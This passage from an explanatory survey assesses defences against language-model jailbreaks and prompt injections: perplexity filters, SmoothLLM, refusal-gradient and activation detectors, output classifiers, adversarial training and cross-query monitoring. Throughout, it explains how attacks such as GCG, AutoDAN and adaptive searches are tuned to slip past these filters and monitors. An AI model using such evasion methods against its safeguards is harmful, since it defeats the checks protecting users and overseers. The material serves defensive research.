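| Text scored | Average loss | Perplexity |
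|---|---|---|
| The 80 ordinary tokens | 3.0 | 20 |
| The 20-token suffix | 10.0 | 22,000 |
| The whole prompt | 4.4 | 81 |

With a perplexity threshold of 1,000, a filter that scores the whole prompt will let it through, but one that scores a 20-token window, sliding one token at a time, will at some point score the suffix alone and block the prompt.

The best window length depends on the attack. If the suffix has only five tokens, a ten-token window also contains five ordinary ones. The window's average loss is then 6.5 and its perplexity 665, which is below the threshold. A shorter window would catch this suffix, but it would also give more weight to a single odd word. A rare surname with a loss of 15, surrounded by tokens with a loss of 3, gives a perplexity of 37 in a 20-token window and 221 in a five-token one. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and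 Contextual Information* tries to identify the individual tokens that belong to an attack, using the context around each one.

### The first tests, in 2023

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GCG to generate 1,407 prompts against Vicuna-7B and measured their perplexity with GPT-2. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000. But some of the study's roughly 175,000 benign prompts scored ten times as high as the attacks. Many of these were very short, whereas prompts with a GCG suffix are fairly long, so the researchers trained a classifier on both perplexity and length.

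The classifier caught 355 of the 359 GCG prompts in the test set, not counting ten that still ended in the row of exclamation marks that GCG starts with. It caught none of the 23 hand-written jailbreaks, although its training data included others from the same collection.

Alon and Kamfonas used a combined score that penalises missed attacks more than false alarms. Without the human-written jailbreaks, the classifier scored 99.1%, while a threshold of 400 on perplexity alone scored 87.0%. If that threshold caught nearly every GCG prompt, its score implies about 250 false alarms among the roughly 26,000 benign prompts in the test set, or about 1%.

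Alon and Kamfonas ran GCG with its default settings and did not test an attack designed to pass the filter. Jain and colleagues tested such an attack on five small open models, using each model to compute the perplexity of its own prompts. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request in Zou and colleagues' collection of harmful requests, so the filter passed all of those requests and could block one only because of text an attacker had added.

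The whole-prompt filter let through about 1% of attacks with ordinary GCG suffixes on one model and practically none on the other four. A filter with ten-token windows let through practically none on any model. But the whole-prompt filter also flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter flagged an average of 8.9%, ranging from 2.5% to 16.2% across models. Jain and colleagues call discarding that many honest requests untenable.

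In the adaptive test, the search's loss included a penalty for high perplexity on the prompt. When the penalty was large enough, nearly all the resulting attacks passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. With a still larger penalty, the attack did worse than the harmful request with no suffix. Shorter suffixes gave a better compromise between passing the filter and jailbreaking the model.

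| Length of suffix | Attack success without the filter | Share that passed ten-token windows |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 32% | 17% |
| 10 tokens | 52% | 32% |
| 5 tokens | 34% | 27% |

If passing the filter and breaking the model were independent, about 17% of the 10-token attacks and about 5% of the 20-token ones would do both. Jain and colleagues concluded that, given the search methods of the time, the filter worked even against an attacker who knew all about it. They left open whether better search methods would defeat it.

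### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even a perplexity filter that catches most attacks can raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If a service receives a million prompts, of which 100 are attacks, and its filter catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the honest prompts, it will raise 95 real alarms and 9,999 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be real.

| Honest prompts flagged | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
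|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 89,991 | 95 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 8.7% |

The first row is close to the average for the windowed filter in 2023. Even a 1% false-alarm rate is a lot for a large service, and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes it as a high rate to tolerate. The table also makes the settings with fewer false alarms look better than they are, because raising the threshold to cut false alarms usually means catching fewer attacks too.

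The false alarms affect some users more than others. Alon and Kamfonas found high perplexities for computer code, mathematical expressions, text in languages other than English, misspelled English and unusual symbols, especially in single words and short phrases. Web addresses can also have high perplexity. A filter that flags 1% of all prompts might flag a much larger share of those from a programmer, or from someone who writes in a language that is rare in the scoring model's training data.

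A single typo can push a short prompt over a perplexity filter's threshold. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) used GPT-2 to score very short film reviews. "This film is good" had a perplexity of 137 and "This film is bad" 237, but "This film is goodd" had 1,045. That is above 1,000, which was about the best threshold Alon and Kamfonas found for a filter based on perplexity alone. The same typo raises perplexity much less in a longer text. If it adds 15 to the total loss, it multiplies the perplexity of a five-token prompt by 20 and that of a 100-token prompt by only 1.16.

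False alarms are less of a problem if the service doesn't automatically reject flagged prompts. Reviewing the 10,094 alarms in the 1% case by hand would take about 168 hours at one minute each, but a second automated check could handle them easily and would have to run on only 1% of the traffic. Jain and colleagues suggest using the filter this way, or as one of several signs that an account belongs to an attacker. The second use needs some care because an honest programmer may set off as many alarms as an attacker.

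### Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini

The Gemini paper tests the filter against prompt injections. In each test, an email or calendar entry contained text meant to make Gemini send a made-up user's private data, such as a passport number, to an attacker. The filter scored only this outside text, with a threshold that flagged at most about 1% of harmless emails. It needed little extra compute, because a model can compute the loss on a text as part of reading it.

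Three automated searches produced the injections. Beam Search added random tokens to a readable instruction and kept those that made the target action more probable. In the other two, Actor Critic and TAP, language models wrote and revised the whole text. The next table shows the share of injections that the filter caught on two versions of Gemini 1.5.

| Search | Uses the target's probabilities | Text | Caught on 1.5 Flash | Caught on 1.5 Pro |
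|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | Yes | Partly unreadable | 75% | 69% |
| Actor Critic | Yes | Readable | 0% | 0% |
| TAP | No | Readable | 0% | 0% |

Actor Critic is the most informative of the three because it used the probability of the target to guide its revisions, which makes it a loss-guided attack, and the filter still caught nothing. The filter detects unpredictable text, which only some loss-guided attacks produce.

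Window length also mattered in a separate comparison by Google DeepMind's researchers. Windows of 20 tokens worked best, catching 81% of Beam Search injections with no false alarms and about 90% with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

The filter did much worse on Gemini 2.0, although these numbers make it look useful at least against unreadable text. For each search, the researchers took the most successful injection that remained after filtering, and counted an attempt as a success only if Gemini obeyed the injection and the filter didn't flag it.

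| Search | No defence | Filter, with injections found without it | Filter, with injections designed to pass it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | 98.6% | 97.8% | 68.0% |
| Actor Critic | 96.8% | 65.4% | 75.0% |
| TAP | 100% | 99.8% | 62.4% |

A filter that caught about three quarters of Beam Search injections left the attack almost as successful as before, probably partly because the two tests measure different things. The first measures the share of injections that the filter catches, and the second measures the success of the best one that gets through. If a search produces ten injections and each has a 25% chance of passing, at least one will pass 94% of the time. The two tests also used different versions of Gemini, and the paper warns that results for the same defence often differed between versions. A real attacker who didn't know which injection would pass would have to try several,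 and the company could log each attempt.

The last column shows that two of the three attacks designed for the filter did worse than the versions that ignored it, although they should have done at least as well. Google DeepMind's researchers suspect that a defence can give the search a poor score to follow but still be easy to beat with injections found elsewhere. An attacker can use whichever version works better, so the higher figure in each row is a better guide to the risk. By that measure, the filter did almost nothing against two of the searches. It reduced Actor Critic's success to 75%, which suggests that the filter flagged some of that search's best injections. This is surprising because the injections are readable text.

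### Attacks that the filter can't see

The simplest way to get past a perplexity filter is to write ordinary prose, as people do in hand-written jailbreaks. In 2023, the classifier missed all 23 human-written prompts for this reason. A tighter threshold wouldn't help much, because these prompts had about the same perplexity as regular text. GPT-Red's message to the vending machine agent, which seemed to come from an administrator, would probably pass for the same reason.

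Searches can also produce fluent text. In *AutoDAN*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe a gradient-based search that scores a suffix for both its effect on the target text and its readability. To test it, they built a filter that used Vicuna-13B to measure the perplexity of the suffix alone, so that the rest of the prompt could not dilute the score. They set the threshold at 884, which 10% of more than 20,000 ordinary user prompts exceeded. The next table gives the results on Vicuna-7B for requests that the searches had not used.

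| Attack | Perplexity of the suffix | Success without the filter | Success with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 287,884 | 96% | 0% |
| GCG with a penalty on perplexity | 1,143 | 87% | 21% |
| AutoDAN | 12 | 88% | 88% |

AutoDAN's suffixes were more predictable than most ordinary prompts, which had a median perplexity of 126. The filter would have had to flag more than 90% of ordinary prompts to push the attack's success below 60%. The judge looked for refusal phrases, which overstated success on this model by about 10 percentage points, but this could hardly explain the difference between 0% and 88%. Vicuna was easy to jailbreak, so the results are better evidence about the filter than about how well the attack would work against a well-defended model.

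Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, avoid disputes over how to judge whether an attack succeeded by counting any answer that contains the word "purple" as forbidden. They trained three small models to avoid the word. A defence based on the prompt's perplexity and length stopped every attack that used an ordinary GCG suffix. When they adapted the attack to the defence, the defence stopped 0% of attacks on one model, 7% on another and 24% on the third.

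Almost all of the adapted prompts had lower perplexity than any of the honest ones, so Kim and colleagues argue that no classifier based on perplexity or length could have separated them correctly. Their argument holds for perplexity averaged over the whole prompt. But the adapted prompts still contained an unreadable suffix, which averaging hid, as in the 80-token example. A windowed filter might well have found it. The result is strong evidence against whole-prompt filters, including the kind Alon and Kamfonas proposed, but much weaker evidence against windowed ones.

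The more recent *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) reports a similar result for injections hidden in documents that an AI system might look up. The malicious documents at first had higher perplexity under GPT-2 than clean ones. After a simple adaptation that left their meaning unchanged, one had a perplexity of 14.4, below the average for clean documents. The paper concludes that perplexity filtering is inadequate as a primary defence against its attack.

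### Does a limit on perplexity make the search harder?

A defender could still argue that the filter is worthwhile, because an attacker who has to keep the text predictable has fewer edits to choose from. As a rough example, suppose one swap in 200 lowers the loss on the target, and one token in 320 reads naturally at a given position. If the two are independent, only one swap in 64,000 does both, and a step that tries 512 random swaps has less than a 1% chance of finding one. The adaptive test by Jain and colleagues seems to show the same thing in practice, since their search couldn't find a jailbreak that both worked and had low perplexity.

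Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) dispute that reading in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. They argue that the low success rates in the 2023 test came from a weak adaptive attack and created a false sense of security.

Their own filter doesn't use a neural network. It estimates the probability of each token from the one before it, by counting pairs of tokens in a very large collection of text:

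P(token, given the previous token) = number of times the pair appears ÷ number of times the previous token appears

The filter takes its probabilities from a table of how often each pair of tokens appears. If "green" appeared 1,000 times and "tea" followed it 50 times, "tea" would have a probability of 0.05 after "green", before any adjustment. Adding 1 to each pair's count then keeps pairs that never appear from getting a probability of zero. The filter computes the perplexity of each stretch of eight tokens and rejects a prompt if any stretch exceeds the threshold. Using a table makes the filter very fast and lets a researcher see which pairs made a prompt look suspicious.

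The threshold let through 99.9% of real text. It stopped nearly all the attacks in the first two rows of the next table until Boreiko and colleagues adapted them. The figures are averages over ten open models.

| Attack | Success without the filter | Success when adapted to the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt with a random search, from Andriushchenko and colleagues | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
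| PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the request | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

The filter slightly reduced the success rates of the first two attacks, but they still did better than PAIR and BEAST, which were designed to produce fluent text. The size of the drop varied between models. On Llama-2-7B, the success rate of the combined attack fell from 82% to 63%, and that of GCG from 36% to 24%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the combined attack fell only from 97% to 96%. The combined attack may lose a smaller share of its successes than GCG because much of its prompt is ordinary human-written prose, and only the string at the end has to change.

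These results conflict less with those of Jain and colleagues than they seem to, because this filter was much less strict. It flagged about 0.1% of legitimate instructions, while the 2023 filters flagged 6% to 9%. Its perplexity threshold was 38,276, and even uniform guessing among the vocabulary's 32,000 tokens would give a perplexity of only 32,000, so a very strange prompt could still pass. The study shows that attackers can easily adapt to a filter that legitimate users would hardly notice, but a much stricter filter might be harder to pass.

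The AutoDAN results partly fill that gap, because that filter flagged 10% of ordinary prompts. On Vicuna-7B, GCG with a perplexity penalty kept only about a quarter of its success, much as Jain and colleagues would have predicted, while AutoDAN's success rate did not fall. On this model at least, the difficulty of evading the filter came largely from the search method. On Guanaco-7B, the filter reduced the penalised GCG's success rate only from 87% to 70%, but that model complied with 28% of the requests without any attack.

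Readability may even help the attacker. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues searched for a suffix using a single request, then tried it on 25 others. With no filter in place, AutoDAN's suffixes succeeded 78% of the time on Vicuna-7B, compared with 44% for GCG's. When suffixes found on Vicuna-7B were used against GPT-3.5, AutoDAN's worked on 66% of requests and GCG's on 17%. A limit on perplexity may rule out strings that exploit the peculiarities of one request or one model. The remaining strings would be harder to find but more likely to work on other requests and models.

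A developer has reason to prefer a lax threshold, because unmodified GCG suffixes have such high perplexities that even the filter that passed 99.9% of real text stopped nearly all of them. A stricter threshold would add some protection against attackers who adapt with a weak search, but it would also wrongly flag much more text from programmers and people who write in rare languages.

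## Other defences against loss-guided attacks

A perplexity filter detects unreadable text, which a loss-guided search can be adapted to avoid. Other defences use features that an attacker may find harder to avoid. For instance, a jailbreak has to overcome a refusal, and a successful one has to end in a harmful answer. The evidence for a defence is weaker if nobody has attacked it with knowledge of how it works. Most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had looked strong until they were attacked this way.

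### Random changes to the prompt

A GCG suffix is brittle as well as unreadable. Changing a few characters often stops it from working, because the search picks each token for its exact effect on the loss. A model can usually still understand an ordinary request with a few typos. SmoothLLM (Robey and colleagues, 2023) uses this difference by making several copies of the prompt and randomly changing some characters in each. It then runs the model on all of them and returns an answer that agrees with the majority.

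An attack that works on 20% of the altered copies succeeds on a majority of five copies only 5.8% of the time, while one that works on 80% does so 94.2% of the time. Voting therefore helps only against attacks that random changes usually spoil. The SmoothLLM paper reported that the defence cut GCG's success rate to below 1% on several models.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a four-copy version of the defence against a loss-guided search that produces readable prompts. The search puts fluent sentences before the harmful request, then adds, removes or replaces whole sentences, and builds on the versions that make a compliant opening most probable. The search measured that probability with the defence in place. On Vicuna-7B, it succeeded on 74% of requests without the defence and 65% with it. Typos do little damage to a prompt that works through its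 meaning, and they can even help an attacker, since the Best-of-N attack consists almost entirely of them.

SmoothLLM's typos also make the model less useful. *Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on general-knowledge questions with four answer choices, where guessing would score 25%. The model scored 27.1% with SmoothLLM and 41.1% with a perplexity filter, which leaves the questions it accepts unchanged.

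### Detectors based on refusal and compliance

Hu and colleagues propose a detector, Gradient Cuff, that depends on how often the model refuses a prompt. They define a quantity called the refusal loss, although it is a probability and not a logarithm:

refusal loss = 1 − probability that the model refuses the prompt

The detector samples ten answers and rejects the prompt if more than half are refusals. A successful jailbreak usually passes this first step, so the second step checks how quickly the refusal loss changes around the prompt. The detector adds a small random vector to the embedding of every token, samples ten more answers and repeats this with ten different vectors. It estimates the gradient of the refusal loss from the changes in the refusal rate and rejects the prompt if the gradient is too large.

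Here is how two prompts to the quiz assistant might behave.

| Prompt | Refusals in ten answers | Refusals after three small changes |
|---|---|---|
| "How many people can play?" | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| A request for the answers from someone posing as the quizmaster | 3 | 6, 1, 8 |

The assistant has no reason to refuse a harmless prompt or anything close to it. A jailbreak prompt has moved the assistant from refusing to mostly complying, but small changes to the prompt can make it refuse again. This can be true of fluent jailbreaks as well as unreadable ones, so the detector can flag prompts that a perplexity filter passes.

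Some of the measured change is probably sampling noise. If the model refuses a prompt 30% of the time, the refusal rates in two sets of ten answers will typically differ by about 0.2 by chance. Dividing by the step size of 0.02 gives a slope of about 10. A prompt that the model never refuses produces no such noise. The second step may therefore partly detect that the model sometimes refuses, which is still useful. But a jailbreak that worked every time, and kept working after small changes, would look like a harmless question.

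Hu and colleagues tested six kinds of attack, including GCG, requests in Base64 and readable prompts written by language models. The table shows the share of attacks that ended in a refusal.

| Defence | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 73.2% | 40.1% |
| SmoothLLM | 76.3% | 41.3% |
| Gradient Cuff, first step only | 69.8% | 29.6% |
| Gradient Cuff, both steps | 88.3% | 74.3% |

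The full detector refused 2.2% of harmless prompts on the Llama model and 3.4% on Vicuna. It also lowered the Llama model's score on the knowledge test to 37.8%. It can sample up to 110 answers for a single prompt. Hu and colleagues reduce the delay by generating many of these answers at once, but the operator still has to pay for the computing power.

Hu and colleagues also adapted three attacks to the detector. Against GCG on Vicuna, the refusal rate fell only from 89.2% to 88.0%. Against PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the request after reading the answers, the rate fell from 69.4% to 35.6%. The GCG result may show that the detector is robust, or only that the adapted search was weak. Boreiko and colleagues argued that the early tests of perplexity filters had the latter problem. Hu and colleagues ran all these tests of the detector themselves.

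*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) pairs each prompt with the answer "Sure" and computes the loss on that word. GCG uses the gradient of a similar loss to decide how to change the prompt. GradSafe instead computes the gradient with respect to the model's weights, which shows how training would have to change the model to make "Sure" more probable. For a harmful request, that would mean undoing some of the model's safety training, so different harmful requests should produce similar gradients.

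The detector compares the gradient from each new prompt with the average gradient from two known harmful prompts. It uses only the parts of the weights where gradients from harmful prompts resembled each other and those from harmless prompts did not. The prompt's wording affects the result only through the gradient, so a jailbreak doesn't escape detection just by being readable.

One experiment supports this explanation. On a test set of 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts, GradSafe scored 0.936 on a measure that combines precision and recall. With a version of the model that had no safety training, the score fell to 0.574, compared with about 0.44 for random guessing.

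GradSafe caught 95.0% of the unsafe prompts in that set, and 85.6% of the prompts it flagged were unsafe. This implies about 32 false alarms, or 13% of the safe prompts. The set is meant to expose detectors that flag safe prompts, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic should be lower. On prompts from real users, GradSafe caught only 66.7% of the unsafe ones. Xie, Fang and colleagues report no test against an attacker who adapted to the detector.

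An independent test in September 2026 gave discouraging results even without such an attacker. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) tested three defences, including GradSafe, against six families of attack. The other two were Llama Guard, a Meta language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, and JBShield, which examines the protected model's internal activations.

| Defence | Attacks it let through | Attacks that succeeded |
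|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 11.0% |
| Llama Guard | 38.7% | 7.1% |
| GradSafe | 62.3% | 10.8% |
| JBShield | 77.0% | 11.0% |

GradSafe blocked more than a third of the attacks, but almost none that would have worked. Counting only blocked attacks can therefore make a detector look more useful than it is. GradSafe's results also varied widely between attacks. It let through 77% of GCG's prompts but only 4% of AutoDAN's, which are readable. Readable attacks were not always easier to catch, since GradSafe let through at least 98.5% of the conversations from ActorAttack, which is also readable and works over several turns.

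### Detectors of internal states

A jailbreak changes the model's activations as well as its answer, and a developer can look for those changes before the model writes anything. JBShield uses the activations at the last token of the prompt to score how closely the prompt resembles harmful requests and how closely it resembles known jailbreaks. It flags the prompt only if both scores are high. Its developers reported a success rate of 0% for GCG, even after adapting the attack to the defence.

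In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) broke the defence with a different adaptation. They kept GCG's method of swapping tokens but replaced its loss on a target text with a score that rewarded suffixes for weakening the model's internal refusal signal and keeping JBShield's harmfulness score below its threshold. The jailbreak score remained high for every suffix, but JBShield raises an alarm only when both scores are high.

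In the strongest of the main tests on Llama-3-8B, the search produced suffixes for 88 of 100 requests, and 47 of these passed the detector and obtained a harmful answer. Derya and Sunar report a success rate of 53.4%, which excludes the 12 requests for which the search found no suffix. A simpler search that only lowered the harmfulness score also succeeded on 47 of 100 requests, so adding a reward for weakening refusal made no difference by this count. Derya and Sunar nevertheless present the combination as an improvement. A search that only weakened refusal succeeded on 6 requests, because JBShield detected nearly all its suffixes.

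JBShield also has a version that alters the model's activations on suspicious prompts to steer it back towards refusal. The combined attack still succeeded on 27 of the 100 requests.

Derya and Sunar then built a replacement detector. It compares the activations with the refusal direction for each of the last five tokens at three layers, which gives 15 numbers. Harmless prompts tend to produce one pattern of numbers and plain harmful requests another. The detector flags prompts whose numbers are far from both patterns, and relies on the model itself to refuse plain harmful requests.

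With a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, the new detector caught all 164 prompts from the attack on JBShield. With a threshold that flagged 1%, it caught 81% of them. When Derya and Sunar attacked the detector with full knowledge of how it worked, their best search succeeded on 7% of requests and took 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. They attribute this to a conflict between the attacker's two aims, since weakening refusal pushes the 15 numbers away from the harmless pattern.

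The risk is probably higher than 7%. The search had a limit of 600 steps per request and used 515 on average, so many attempts ran out of steps. More importantly, the detector missed 42% of prompts from PAIR, which had not been adapted to evade it. An attacker who knew about the detector could start with readable prompts of that kind. Derya and Sunar tested only Llama-3-8B, and theirs are the only results for the new detector.

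A simpler detector of this type, which applied a linear formula to the activations of one middle layer, blocked none of the attacks in Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests. It scored a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 93% of the time, but the search found attack prompts whose scores fell within the harmless range.

### Classifiers of requests and answers

A classifier can judge whether a request or an answer is harmful without looking for signs of a particular attack. This is especially useful for answers, because a useful answer has to contain the forbidden information however the attacker phrases the request. To get past a classifier of answers, the attacker must make the model disguise the answer so that the classifier doesn't detect it but the attacker can still understand it.

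Classifiers that screen requests are easier to mislead. *DecipherGuard* (2025) found that the defence rates of Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation tool dropped by 24% to 37% when jailbreak techniques disguised the unsafe requests.

In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, a classifier that checked both requests and answers was by far the strongest of seven safeguards. It reduced the success rate of the readable search from 74% to 3%. Five of the others, including a windowed perplexity filter, had no clear effect. But an attack in which a language model rewrote its own prompts got past the classifier on 19% of requests with a thirtieth of the search budget, so the 3% partly reflected the limits of the readable search.

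The best-known classifiers built for this purpose are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers (2025). Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content, which it calls a constitution, and used language models to turn it into training examples in many languages and styles. One classifier checks the prompt, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop the model partway.

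Anthropic first invited outsiders to test a prototype by looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours and didn't find one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests for general use. A later version refused only 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic than the unprotected model and needed 23.7% more computing power. It cut the success rate of a large set of machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. In a public challenge that Anthropic opened in February 2025, four participants passed all eight levels against this version, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

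The 2026 successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, classifies each answer together with the conversation that produced it, because an answer in code or metaphor may look harmless by itself. A classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. Anthropic reports that the system refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic and that it held up well in 1,700 hours of attacks by people.

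Anthropic ran or organised all of these tests. They provide strong evidence about attackers who can see only the model's answers, but much less about a search guided by the classifiers' own scores, which outsiders can't obtain.

### Training against strong attackers

Developers can also train the model on attacks. The main risk is that the model learns to resist only those attacks. R2D2, the model trained to resist GCG, was very vulnerable to a hand-written prompt with a different structure. OpenAI tried to avoid this problem when it trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, its automated attacker.

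Wallace and colleagues describe how GPT-Red learned by competing with a group of defending models trained alongside it. Each defender earned a reward for resisting an attack and completing the user's original task, so it couldn't do well by refusing everything. As the defenders learned to resist one method, GPT-Red had to find another. In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. Training against several defenders encouraged it to look for each one's weaknesses.

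In one prompt-injection test, OpenAI let GPT-Red attack each of its recent models. GPT-Red's success rate fell with each new model and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. None of the human attacks from the 2025 competition worked on GPT-5.6, though the judge wrongly marked one as a success. The largest improvement was against injections that imitate the model's own reasoning, so that it treats the attacker's instructions as its own conclusions. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

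OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of one collection of attacks and tested it on the stronger half, and it kept all coding tasks out of training. On these harder tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. These results are better evidence of general robustness than the result below 4%, which comes from the same attacker that supplied the training data.

Only OpenAI has measured these results, and most of them concern prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks that seek forbidden content, attacks over several turns and attacks through images. OpenAI's later figures suggest that the robustness doesn't fully carry over. In its cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests.

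Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion after training Gemini 2.5 on prompt injections. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that the training made attacks harder without noticeably reducing the model's performance on other tasks, but that it isn't enough without other defences. Here, too, the developer tested its own model. The paper adds that better instruction-following can make a model easier to attack, which Labunets and colleagues suspected was true of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

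### Combining defences

Companies often use several defences in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If two defences let through a share p₁ and p₂ of the same attacks, then

share that passes both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. If each lets through 10% and they fail independently, only 1% of attacks pass both. If the correlation is 0.6, the share is 6.4%.

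Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether their seven safeguards failed on different requests. For comparison, they ran the same attack twice on the unprotected model, and the two sets of successes had a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly different from that. Much of the overlap arose because some requests are easier to jailbreak whatever the defence. The search generated new prompts for each safeguard, so these correlations can't go directly into the formula, which requires both defences to receive the same prompt, but they give no support for assuming that failures are independent.

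False alarms also add up when safeguards are combined. Alotaibi and Ahmed set each safeguard that had a threshold to block 1% of ordinary instructions. Together, the safeguards refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60% they had predicted from the separate results. Many of the test prompts resembled harmful requests, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals, but the result shows that a threshold set on one kind of harmless text can work badly on another.

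### Monitoring across queries

All the defences so far judge one prompt or conversation at a time. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) classifies defences by whether they examine single tokens, whole prompts and answers, or whole conversations. A search can start a new conversation for every attempt, so even a defence that examines whole conversations would miss the connection between attempts.

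A company that compared requests across conversations could detect the search. GCG tests 512 versions of a prompt at each step, and each differs from the current prompt by one token. If an attacker sent these versions to the company's service, they would form an obvious cluster, even if no single prompt looked suspicious. The company could then block the account before the search succeeded.

Stopping an attacker early would hinder some searches much more than others. If a company blocked an account after 100 near-identical requests, GCG wouldn't finish its first step. But the Best-of-N attack had about half of its successes against Claude 3.5 Sonnet within 100 tries, so this limit would have prevented only the other half. An attacker could also spread the requests over many accounts.

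Many honest customers also send near-identical requests. A business that uses a model to sort 10,000 emails may send the same long instructions every time and change only a short message. The model's provider would therefore need a second sign of an attack, such as an unusually high rate of refusals. The refusal rate would be harder to use with a model trained to give partial answers instead of flat refusals.

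There is little public evidence that companies look for searches in this way. In its documentation for GPT-5, OpenAI asked developers to attach a stable identifier to each end user's requests, to help it find people who break its rules. The identifier would let OpenAI connect one person's attempts across conversations, but asking for it doesn't show that OpenAI compares prompts for small, systematic changes.

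Monitoring can't detect a search that runs on the attacker's own copy of an open model, or on a simulation like the one GPT-Red used before it sent its message to the vending machine agent.
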